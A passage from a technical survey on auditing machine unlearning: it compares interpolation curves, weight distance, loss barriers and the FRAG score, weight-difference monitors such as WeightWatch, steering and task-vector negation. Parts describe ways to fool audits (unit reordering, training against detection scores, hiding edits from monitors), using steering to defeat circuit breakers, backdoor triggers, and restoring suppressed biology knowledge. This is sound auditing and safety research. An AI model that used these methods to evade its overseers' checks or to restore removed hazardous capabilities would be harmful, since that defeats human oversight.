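Comparisons between methods raise a similar problem. Cheng and Amiri found that forget-set scores changed smoothly between the model treated with gradient ascent and the models treated with every other method, and took this as a sign that all the methods handle the forget set in similar ways. But in Lee and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent with no protection for the retain set reduced recitation, knowledge and retain scores to zero. If the same happened in Cheng and Amiri's experiments, the smooth paths may show only that scores decline steadily as a working model is blended with a broken one.

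### Why the curve cannot separate suppression from erasure

A made-up example with two weights shows the main limit of the method. Suppose a model faces a question with two possible answers, and its score for the correct one is

s = w + b

where w is the stored fact and b is a block that the model can learn during unlearning. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means a 50% guess. The original model has the weights (w, b) = (3, 0). One developer suppresses the fact by adding a strong block, which gives (3, −5). Another erases it and leaves a weaker block behind, which gives (0, −2). Both treated models score −2.

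| t | Weights on the way to the suppressed model | Weights on the way to the erased model | Score on both paths | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | (3, −2.5) | (1.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | (3, −5) | (0, −2) | −2 | 0.12 |

The score is 3 − 5t on both paths, so the two curves are identical. Moving back from t = 1 to t = 0.5 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.62 in both cases. On the first path, the move weakens a block on a fact the treated model still contains. On the second, the treated model contains none of the fact, and the move restores half of it from the original.

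If only the block decays to zero, perhaps because someone trains the model further on unrelated material, the suppressed model returns to a score of 3 and answers correctly 95% of the time. The erased model rises only to a score of 0, which means it is guessing. This test distinguishes the two models because it adds no weights from the original.

The example also has a threshold, even though the network contains no switch. The weights change at a constant rate, but a model that always gives the more likely answer answers correctly before t = 0.6 and incorrectly after it.

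An auditor therefore cannot tell suppression from erasure by an interpolation curve alone, because the original supplies the missing knowledge. Comparing the curve with one for a retrained reference does not help, since the two treated models have the same curve. In a real network the curves would rarely match exactly, and differences in their shape might carry some information. But nobody has established which shape belongs to which kind of removal, and there are reasons to be careful about guessing. When Vlaar and Frankle varied the training of image classifiers, the shape of the loss curve between the starting weights and the finished network did not reliably indicate the network's accuracy. At fixed step sizes, for instance, the setting that gave a long plateau also gave better accuracy than those that gave a steady decline in loss.

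The curve is more useful for measuring how much a removal harms the model's other capabilities. If the forget score falls while retain and general scores hold steady, the removal is selective, at least in the model's behaviour. If all of them fall together, much of the apparent forgetting is general damage. The curve also shows whether the blends between the two models work at all, which matters because Siddiqui and colleagues found that barriers on this path help predict how easily a capability returns. Interpolating one block of layers at a time while the rest stay fixed, as Vlaar and Frankle do, can narrow down where the change has its effect. Blending toward a pretrained base model instead of the original tests something different, because the base may never have had the capability.

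## Predicting recovery from weight distance and loss barriers

An interpolation curve describes the path between two models, but an auditor usually wants to know whether the capability would return if someone fine-tuned the treated model. The direct way to find out is a relearning attack, but attacks take computing time, and a failed one may only mean that the auditor chose a weak attack. Researchers have therefore looked for a number that an auditor can compute from the two sets of weights and that predicts the result. The simplest candidates are the loss barrier between the models and the distance between them:

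distance = ‖θ_treated − θ_original‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all weights)

The weights of the three-weight model in the background section changed by −0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the weight distance is about 0.45. Calculating either the weight distance or the loss barrier requires the original weights, so both measures are more useful to auditors than to attackers.

### Evidence from image classifiers

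The evidence that weight distance and loss barriers predict recovery comes mainly from the airplane experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on retained pictures alone brought back what several removal methods had apparently deleted. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and used 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class, as the forget set. Fine-tuning returned accuracy on the forget set to nearly 100% for three methods: circuit breakers, SCRUB (which trains the model's answers on the forget set away from the original's), and random relabelling of the forget set.

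The retrained classifier already recognised typical airplanes, and most airplanes are typical, so Siddiqui and colleagues used unusual ones, those with the lowest published scores for how reliably networks recognise a picture without having trained on it. They also repeated the test with 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes. Adding some of this forget set to the fine-tuning data did not help the retrained classifier recognise the rest, since training on one unusual picture helps little with another. Many treated classifiers still returned to nearly 100% accuracy.

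The vulnerable methods moved the weights only a short distance, and SCRUB, for example, left no loss barrier on the straight line back to the original weights. Two methods that resisted better moved the weights further and produced a barrier. Both keep training on the retain set while penalising large weights, which gradually shrinks the weights that the retained pictures do not need. There was also a barrier between the retrained classifier and the original, even though both started from the same random weights.

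A plausible explanation is that a model close to the original still has most of its internal features, and training on retained pictures strengthens them again. But this comparison cannot establish that distance causes resistance, because the methods also differed in how much they damaged the model and in which weights they changed.

### Creating distance or a barrier on purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the idea by designing three unlearning methods around it. The first adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. The second directly rewards distance from the original model during training. The third uses a technique that Lubana and colleagues developed for separating mechanisms. It creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and unlearned models.

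Noise and rewarded distance made the classifiers much harder to restore than earlier methods did. The deliberate barrier protected them less, although it was larger than the barriers from other methods. The weights had moved relatively little in that case. So a developer can create a barrier without getting the resistance that usually accompanies one. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicted recovery more reliably than the barrier did.

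Classifiers that resisted recovery better were less accurate on ordinary test pictures. After training with a weight penalty for one pass through the data, then fine-tuning on retained pictures, the classifier scored almost 100% on the forget set and 93.7% on the test set. With 100 passes of the same training, accuracy on the forget set recovered only to 66%, and test accuracy was 92.8%. With noise, the figures were 59% and 89.6%.

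The ranking of the methods was also less stable than the overall pattern. The deliberate barrier gave substantial protection on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. On the larger ResNet-34, the method that rewards distance became vulnerable when the researchers reused its earlier settings, which they suspect needed retuning. An auditor therefore cannot safely assume that a method that resisted relearning on one model will resist it on another.

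### Scoring which weights moved

Distance measures how far the weights moved but not which ones moved. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that the location of the change matters more, and they propose the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) to score it.

Their argument starts from how fine-tuning changes a weight. A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. If L is the loss, the gradient for one weight is

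∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

The weight's gradient has the input x_j as a factor. If x_j is zero on all the retained data, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning on that data cannot move the weight, so a change the developer made to it should survive the attack.

Real inputs are rarely exactly zero on one set of texts, so FRAG uses a ratio. The auditor runs the original model on sample texts from the forget set and the retain set, and records the average size of each input on both, written x_j^f and x_j^r. Each weight then gets two importance scores:

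F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / (x_j^r + ε)

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / (x_j^f + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. F is high for weights that matter mainly to the forget set, and R is high for weights that matter mainly to the retain set. The auditor squares every weight change to get D_ij = (ΔW_ij)² and compares the pattern of changes with each pattern of importance:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

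The cosine of two lists of numbers is their dot product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. If neither list has negative entries, the cosine ranges from 0, when no position is nonzero in both lists, to 1, when the lists are proportional.

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input has size 2 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set, and the second weight's input has size 1 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set. Then F = (4, 0.5) and R = (0.25, 2). If a removal moves only the first weight by one unit, its cosines with F and R are 0.99 and 0.12, so FRAG is 0.87. If it moves only the second weight by one unit, FRAG is −0.87, although the distance is 1 in both cases. Moving both weights equally gives a FRAG of zero.

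The gradient argument covers only the first small step of fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Changes in earlier layers may later activate an input that was inactive, and some training procedures shrink every weight regardless of its gradient. The argument is also weaker against an attacker who has part of the forget set, because that data activates the inputs again.

Chen and colleagues based a removal method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), on the same principle. FRP sets to zero a small share of the weights, those that are large and important to the forget set but not to the retain set. The main version removes 3% of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers.

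### How well the scores predicted recovery

The main test used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and the TOFU benchmark of invented authors. Chen and colleagues applied five removal methods to both models with three sizes of forget set, which gave 30 treated models that still worked. They fine-tuned each on the forget and retain sets and measured the rise in extraction strength on the forgotten answers. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether FRAG and distance had ranked the models correctly. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, since higher scores should go with less recovery.

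FRAG reached −0.78 and distance −0.36. FRP was designed around the same principle as FRAG, so the researchers repeated the calculation without FRP. On the remaining 24 models, FRAG reached −0.74 and distance only −0.10. For the 3-billion-parameter model alone, with FRP still excluded, distance had the wrong sign, at +0.13.

The figures for FRAG need checking. Ranking the 24 models by the individual scores that Chen and colleagues list gives a correlation of only about −0.27, and rounding in the list is too small to explain the difference from their reported result. The same calculation for distance reproduces their −0.10, so the evidence that distance predicts poorly here is firmer than the evidence that FRAG predicts well.

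The results for the 1-billion-parameter model and the largest forget set show where each predictor fails. FRAG is given as a percentage. "Selective pruning" is an older method that removes whole neurons.

| Model | Distance from original | FRAG (%) | Usefulness before attack | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 3.3 | not given | 0.593 | 0.010 |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.442 | 0.430 |
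| NPO | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.402 | 0.300 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.577 | 0.644 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.269 | 0.499 | 0.144 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 2.083 | 0.408 | 0.059 |

The retrained reference recovered least, yet its weights were far closer to the original's than those of either pruned model. A model can therefore lack the knowledge without being far from the original. The retrained image classifier started from random weights, while the retrained TOFU model shares its pretraining with the original and is much closer to it as a result, so no fixed distance can serve as a pass mark across different kinds of removal.

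FRAG separates the two pruning methods from the rest but does little to distinguish the rest from one another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their figures suggest the problem is serious. RMU had a higher FRAG than NPO in five of the six combinations of model and forget set, and the two were equal in the sixth. Yet RMU recovered between two and ten times as much as NPO in every combination. Distance ranked the pair correctly in three of the six. This comparison probably matters most in practice, since most developers would use something like NPO or RMU rather than pruning.

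A comparison of the two pruning methods at nearly equal distance gives cleaner evidence that location matters. At about 120 units from the original, extraction strength rose by 0.144 after selective pruning and 0.049 after FRP. The control is imperfect because FRP also left the model less useful, with a score of 0.366 against 0.499 for selective pruning.

Chen and colleagues also used random noise as a control, adding it to the feed-forward weights of the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until the distance was 404, similar to FRP's 443. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and did not rise after fine-tuning. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing and so had almost nothing to recover, but it might look robust if judged only by distance and recovery. Its FRAG was 0.39%, far below FRP's 9.2% but higher than RMU's 0.19%. Distance and FRAG mean little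 for a model that has not first passed a test of forgetting.

Barriers were even less informative than distance. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found a barrier of exactly zero for 42 models treated with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP, although these methods differed greatly in how much of the removed capability returned. The only models with a barrier were four made by selective pruning. This contradicts the pattern in image classifiers, but it fits other evidence that fine-tuned language models are usually well connected.

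FRAG also depends heavily on how it measures importance. When Chen and colleagues replaced their measure with Fisher information, a common estimate of how sensitive the loss is to each weight, the correlation on 15 models changed from −0.92 to +0.57, which has the wrong sign. Two other replacements gave −0.79 and −0.84. Chen and colleagues tested these alternatives on the same small set of models, so it is unclear whether their measure would also be the best on other models.

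FRP reduced the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU reduced it only to 78.2%. Chen and colleagues advise developers who need a useful model to prune only as many weights as the required forgetting demands.

### Other tests on language models

Two other studies give more support to weight distance as a predictor of recovery. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method, REPO, with NPO and with DPO, a common form of safety training. REPO moved the weights substantially further and resisted relearning better. But the study compares only three methods. REPO's extra changes were also concentrated between the middle and final layers, so the result is equally compatible with the view that the location of the changes matters.

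Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, changed the amount of movement deliberately, which is a stronger test. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, suppressed its Korean, and then damaged its weights:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_treated + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the suppressed model it replaces. Distillation then repaired the damaged model by training it to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The repaired model relearned Korean more slowly as α increased, and the relationship was roughly linear. The size of the noise mattered much less, and in another experiment shrinking the weights also helped. The protection may therefore come from destroying what the weights store, with distance as a side effect. Distillation restores only what appears in the suppressed model's outputs, so it has no obvious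 way to restore hidden knowledge.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that the starting weights matter. The researchers trained two models to imitate one that had never seen Korean, until both matched its outputs almost perfectly. The one that started from the weights of a Korean-speaking model relearned the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the model they had imitated. However, replacing old weights takes a lot of computation, and the strongest version of the treatment used 60–80% as much as full retraining. In a test on Google's Gemma-2-2B that used less computation, the treatment lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%.

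In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) propose damage to retained knowledge as a predictor of recovery, one that seems to conflict with weight distance. They ran 50 removals on Llama-3.1-8B and attacked each in the same way. Forgetting that occurred before the loss on retained text rose by 0.1% survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible.

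They attribute this to features that many facts share. When they made a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the change weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" by 84% as much. Later training on other facts repairs the shared features, which also restores the forgotten fact. By this account, a damaging update can move the weights a long way without protecting against recovery. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error on these runs, so it may not apply to other models.

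This need not contradict the experiments with noise. If a removal works by breaking a feature that retained facts also use, repairing those facts also restores the forgotten one. Heavy noise probably also damages the forgotten fact itself, and there is no reason to expect training on retained data to rebuild it. The amount of damage would then matter less than whether repairing the model also repairs the forgotten fact. FRAG is an attempt to estimate something similar in advance. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also measures where an update takes effect, by comparing the forgotten concept with closely related knowledge, but treats this separately from whether the forgotten knowledge can return.

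The curvature of the loss surface may also partly explain recovery. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes research in which NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, a narrow low point on the loss surface from which a small change in the weights can undo the removal. Sharpness-aware training aims for a flatter region. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that this training reduced recovery slightly and inconsistently, and often made the model less useful. Auditors do not yet have a dependable way to predict recovery from curvature.

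### How developers could game the scores

Developers can easily inflate weight distance by reordering a network's units. Suppose a hidden layer has two units. The first has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has weights of 1 and 2. For an input of 1, the network computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Swapping the units doesn't change the output or how the network would respond to fine-tuning, but the distance between the original and swapped lists of weights is about 3.2. A loss barrier may also appear, because the network halfway between the two has incoming weights of 2 and outgoing weights of 1.5, so it computes 6 instead of 5.

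A developer could do this throughout a large model and report a large weight distance and a high loss barrier without removing any more of the capability. An auditor can guard against this by matching the units of the two models before comparing them. *BUMP* (2026) describes earlier work in which such matching eliminated the barrier between two networks. Some continuous changes, such as certain rotations of internal representations, also leave a language model's outputs the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) presents a matching method that covers these changes.

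FRAG has different weaknesses. It is a cosine, so it ignores the size of an edit. Shrinking an edit a thousandfold leaves the score unchanged, even if the smaller edit removes nothing. FRAG also squares the changes, so a few large ones can dominate the score. In principle, a developer could suppress a capability with an ordinary method, then make a few large changes to weights with high forget importance, and still leave most of the knowledge in place. Nobody appears to have tested this.

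In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of gaming for another kind of score. Their score, J-Access, measures how often a forgotten concept is still detectable in a model's intermediate layers when the model does not mention it. They computed it for 398 treated models and attacked some of them. Models with higher scores tended to need fewer fine-tuning steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score correlated less strongly with how much forgotten knowledge returned, at +0.35, and at only +0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the ones an auditor would most need to rank. It was no better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return.

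Song and colleagues then trained models to lower the score during removal. With the strongest pressure, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, which suggested that less knowledge remained, but the share of facts that came back after an attack rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the remaining knowledge harder for the test to detect. Distance and FRAG could fail in the same way if developers trained against them, and the manufactured barrier in image classifiers is a mild example. Even without such training, a developer who makes many treated models and submits the one with the best score is selecting partly for errors in the score.

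### How an auditor should use them

These scores are most useful for deciding which models to attack first. On the 1-billion-parameter model, FRAG took 25 seconds to compute, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack Chen and colleagues report. The time saved matters to an auditor with hundreds of candidate models, but much less to one judging a single release. The auditor should first discard models that still show the removed capability or no longer work, then compare the rest with a retrained reference and a copy with random noise added to its weights. Comparisons are safer within one architecture and one type of removal method, and the auditor should still check the ranking against real attacks on a few of the models.

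The auditor should also choose the sample texts for FRAG and keep them secret from the developer. The developer should disclose whether any such score influenced training or the choice of model. A small distance or a low FRAG is a reason to test a model thoroughly, but it does not prove that the capability will return. A high score should never replace the fine-tuning test, especially when the developer knew in advance which score the auditor would use.

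## Finding the edit in the weight difference

Weight distance and FRAG each reduce a removal to a single number. An auditor with the original and treated models can learn more from the same weight difference, including which inputs trigger the edit and roughly what it does to them, without seeing the developer's training data. The main tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weight differences into separate directions of change.

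### Splitting a weight change into directions

A layer's weights form matrices, and each matrix W turns a list of input activations x into an output Wx. If a removal changes the matrix by ΔW = W_treated − W_original, the output for the same input changes by ΔWx. The decomposition writes this change as a sum:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern and each u is an output direction, all of length 1. The singular value s measures how strongly the pattern drives the output direction, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the change.

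Suppose ΔW has the rows (4.8, 3.6) and (6.4, 4.8). All four weights have changed, but the matrix equals 10uvᵀ with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), so its rank is one. The edit adds (6, 8) to the output for an input equal to v, and nothing for an input at right angles to v, such as (−0.6, 0.8). A matrix with 7.07 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere has the same weight distance, 10, but its singular values are both 7.07, so no direction stands out.

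Training tends to produce concentrated edits when the examples have something in common. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work out the extreme case, where a layer receives the same input v at every step. If g is the gradient at the layer's output and η (eta) is the step size, T steps add up to

ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) vᵀ

which has rank one at most, however long the training lasts. Real data vary, so real edits usually have more terms, but an edit aimed at a narrow topic may still have only a few strong ones. A 2026 red-team exercise found that the edit made by one unlearning method was almost rank one.

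Noise in the weight difference can also hide a concentrated edit. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) models a fine-tuning change as a few strong directions plus random-like noise left over from training on small batches. If an m × n matrix held only independent random changes with standard deviation σ (sigma), its singular values would stay below about σ(√m + √n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the limit is 128σ. An edit with one singular value of 200σ would stand out clearly, although its weight distance is less than 5% of the noise's. If the same edit were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, its strength would be about 3σ in each, and it would disappear into the noise.

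Their experiments support the idea that the strong directions contain most of what the training was meant to teach. They fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each, then kept only the part of each weight change that was well above the noise. The filtered models kept 97.3% of their scores on the tasks they had been trained for and, on average, regained 80.9% of the accuracy they had lost on other tests during fine-tuning. This was ordinary fine-tuning, so the split between the strong and diffuse parts may be less clean when a capability is removed. The results still suggest that the diffuse part of a weight difference can cause much of the collateral damage, so an auditor should not dismiss it as harmless noise.

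### Detecting questions on the removed topic

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strong directions in a monitor called WeightWatch. In each layer, they decompose the weight changes of two matrices, the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the feed-forward block. Both write into the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix in all but the last three layers, which gives 1,160 directions for a 32-layer model. The design builds on a finding by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along such directions.

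WeightWatch first runs the treated model on ordinary conversations and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations of any token (a word or part of one). It then flags a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges, and widens the range to include it. Suppose one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.12 in ordinary chat, and a question on a removed topic reaches 0.31. WeightWatch flags that question and raises the upper limit to 0.31, so a later question that reaches 0.30 passes on this direction.

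More ordinary traffic means fewer false positives. A new conversation has a 1/n chance of being the lowest of n on a given direction and the same chance of being the highest, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 27,000 conversations, roughly the number in the unlearning tests, this upper bound is about 9%. The measured rates were below 2%, probably because one unusual conversation often falls outside many ranges.

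The tests used three published models: Zephyr after RMU, Llama 3 with circuit breakers, and WHP ("Who's Harry Potter"), a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on altered facts about the books. The researchers filtered each model's removed topic out of the ordinary conversations, then asked the model about it.

| Treated model | Questions flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chat |
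|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

A flag means that the question activates the edit unusually strongly. It helps confirm which topic the developer targeted, but it does not prove that the model still has the knowledge, because the same question might also activate an edit that had erased it.

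### Partial recovery

Zhong and Raghunathan also steered the treated models, changing their activations along the flagged directions while the models answered. Unlike interpolation, which supplies missing knowledge from the original model's weights, steering adds none of those weights, so if correct answers return, the treated model probably still had the knowledge.

After RMU, steering raised Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before RMU. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 34.3%, compared with 44.0% before. Steering recovered about 77% of the lost points in biology and 39% in cybersecurity, while general knowledge scores barely moved. These percentages are shares of the drop, although the paper calls them shares of the original performance. They come from a sensitive setting that flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs.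 At a false positive rate of 0.94%, steering recovered only 26% of the lost points in biology and 20% in cybersecurity.

For biology, this is fairly strong evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge. It also weakens the inference Li and colleagues drew when simple classifiers found almost nothing in the activations after RMU. The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret, because the points that did not return may reflect knowledge that RMU erased or directions that the method missed.

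Steering also defeated the circuit breakers. One kind of prompt attack had a 0% success rate against the protected model on its own and an 82% success rate when combined with steering. The paper compares the 82% with an earlier rate of 9.6%, but that rate is for a different attack.

Steering mostly failed to undo WHP. When asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the Harry Potter books, the treated model placed it in an invented "Harry Huggins" story. With steering, the model named the right series but said R.L. Stine wrote it.

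### Why the results differ by method

Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that WHP's training changed the model's beliefs. They did not test this, but it fits how the three methods work. RMU and circuit breakers push activations away from their normal values, and an intervention along the same directions can counter the push. The WHP model learned specific false facts, and weakening those does not supply the true ones. The true facts may still be in the weights, so failing to recover them by steering does not prove that they were erased.

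It is less clear why WeightWatch flagged so few questions for RMU, the method whose effects it partly reversed. Steering with narrower normal ranges nearly tripled the recovery in biology, so some questions must have activated the right directions without leaving the wider ranges. Related material in the ordinary conversations can widen a range. Zhong and Raghunathan saw something similar with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a secret trigger in the prompt. WeightWatch flagged only 27% of the prompts containing a trigger for a model whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in the ordinary conversations, compared with 53% for a similar model with rarer triggers. Harmless biology in those conversations could also have widened the ranges in the RMU test, although nobody has checked.

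Finding the directions requires the original weights, so the recovery results matter mainly as evidence about the treated models. An auditor could strengthen that evidence by steering along random directions and running the same procedure on a retrained reference model.

### Reading an unknown edit

WeightWatch can help an auditor who doesn't know which topic to ask about, because the conversations with the highest and lowest values along each direction often share a subject. In those conversations, "Harry Potter" appeared 94 times for the WHP model, against two for the RMU model and four for the circuit-breaker model. The evidence for RMU was weaker, with 30 mentions of "virus" against 11 and 18 for the other two models.

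These conversations also revealed side effects. The RMU model produced gibberish after a news article about West Nile virus, and the circuit-breaker model did the same when a user asked in Ukrainian how to stay safer online. Both failures are useful to an auditor because a removal that disrupts ordinary news or security advice is probably broader than the developer intended.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns the directions into words, so the auditor needs no conversation on the removed topic. It scores every word in the vocabulary by how strongly a direction would promote it at the model's output, after correcting for how later layers change the direction. One test model mentioned whales whenever the prompt contained a secret string. The highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th out of 72,558 without the correction and first with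 it. The corrected method put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered five different backdoors.

These behaviours were planted rather than removed, and a missing behaviour may not correspond to any particular word. The closest case to a removal was a model that stopped refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Refusal words ranked near the top, but for one version of the model they ranked just as high in a control trained on the same prompts with ordinary refusals. An auditor could tell from the words that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. An auditor of an unlearned model would need a similar control, such as the original model after ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set. If "virus" ranked first for both models, the auditor would know only that both had been trained on text about viruses.

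Other researchers use a trained model to interpret the difference. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language. The add-on worked for hidden behaviours and newly learned facts in what the paper calls proof-of-concept settings. *WaXup* (2026) improves the training of such tools by averaging fine-tuned models to create more examples, but averaging cannot supply behaviours that none of the models had. Such a tool might therefore describe an unfamiliar removal badly.

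Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare activations instead of weights. They train a network to describe the original and treated models' activations on general text with one shared set of features, then look for features that have weakened or strengthened. For three models treated with RMU, these changes predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which subjects in a general knowledge test the models would do worse on, compared with 47% for random guessing. The method is better at detecting collateral damage than at testing whether the target knowledge remains. Any of these methods that can show an auditor which topic was removed could also show an outsider who has both versions of the model.

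### What these methods miss

WeightWatch is unreliable without the earlier model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed only the final weights of five backdoored models, they caught every triggered prompt on two of them. On another, they caught 7% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary inputs. Pretraining probably hides the edit in such cases. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B increased the largest singular values of its weight matrices but left the rest largely unchanged.

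The earlier model should also come from immediately before the removal. In the backdoor experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. They warn that in a larger and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mainly reflect the legitimate training. A removal made as part of a general update could go unnoticed for the same reason.

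WeightWatch also misses any behaviour that does not occur in the conversations the auditor examines. Nor does the lack of a matching direction show that the developer left a subject out of training. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled training examples for OLMo, an open model with public training data, were political, but none of the model's directions received a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the training may not have changed the model's behaviour on politics.

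A developer can deliberately hide an edit. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the whale model's hidden units, which did not change its answers, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from first place to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, because the method examines only those that write to it. Matching the two models' units, which also defends against an inflated weight distance, can undo the reordering. A quick check of which matrices changed would expose the selective training.

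Comparing outputs still worked despite both tricks. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) lists the words whose scores fine-tuning raised most often on general text, and a whale-related word stayed in first place. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to avoid such words on prompts without the trigger, the highest-ranked one fell to 8,582nd on that list, while the corrected weight method still ranked one first. Auditors should therefore compare both outputs and weights.

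### Comparing the edit with a known direction

The decomposition finds the strongest changes, whatever they are. If the auditor suspects a particular change, a contrastive weight direction gives a more specific test. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, using otherwise similar data, and subtracts one from the other:

d = θ_show − θ_avoid

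Anything both copies learned, such as the answer format, roughly cancels out. The cosine between d and a task vector τ then measures how closely the edit points in the direction of the behaviour.

Suppose the two copies change three weights by (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), so d = (0, 2, 0). Edits of (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0) are the same size, but their cosines with d are 0.6 and −0.6.

One possible use is to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) credits Fierro and Roger with linking this effect to behavioural directions in weight space. In the paper's own experiments, deleting weights that mattered for one harmful subject often reduced the misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on another.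 The different fine-tunes therefore seem to rely partly on the same weights, which is why a cosine might detect the misalignment.

The evidence for this use is still preliminary, and a raw cosine is hard to interpret. Fine-tunes of the same model may resemble each other even when they are harmless, so the auditor would have to know how high the cosine goes for harmless fine-tunes before choosing a threshold. Random directions are too low a baseline. In a model with 7 billion weights, two of them would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, and by that standard even 0.01 would look remarkable.

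Activation-based monitoring has more complete error rates. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tracked seven activation directions across 468 checkpoints from four models. Their monitor missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others, but they found that it may need recalibration for other training set-ups.

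To examine a removal, an auditor could build the contrastive direction from two copies of the model, one trained to refuse questions on a harmless topic and the other trained to answer them. A high cosine similarity between this direction and the removal's weight difference would suggest that the developer had mainly taught the model to refuse. A low similarity would not rule out suppression, because methods such as RMU block knowledge without teaching refusal.

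## Removing a capability by negation, and adding it back

A developer can use a task vector to remove a capability as well as to study a removal. Subtracting the vector from the model's weights takes little computation, and anyone who has the vector can add it back with just as little. This makes negation a good case for studying what a removal leaves behind.

### The recipe and its first results

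The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour and subtracts the resulting task vector τ, scaled by a strength λ, from the original weights. Developers commonly choose the λ that most weakens the unwanted behaviour while keeping accuracy on a control task above 95% of its original level.

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues used negation to remove eight image-recognition tasks, one at a time, from CLIP, a family of models that label pictures by matching them with text descriptions. With the largest model, average accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, still above the roughly 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large general set of photographs, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs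 fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. These experiments measured only the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether the abilities were still in the weights.

### When subtraction is selective

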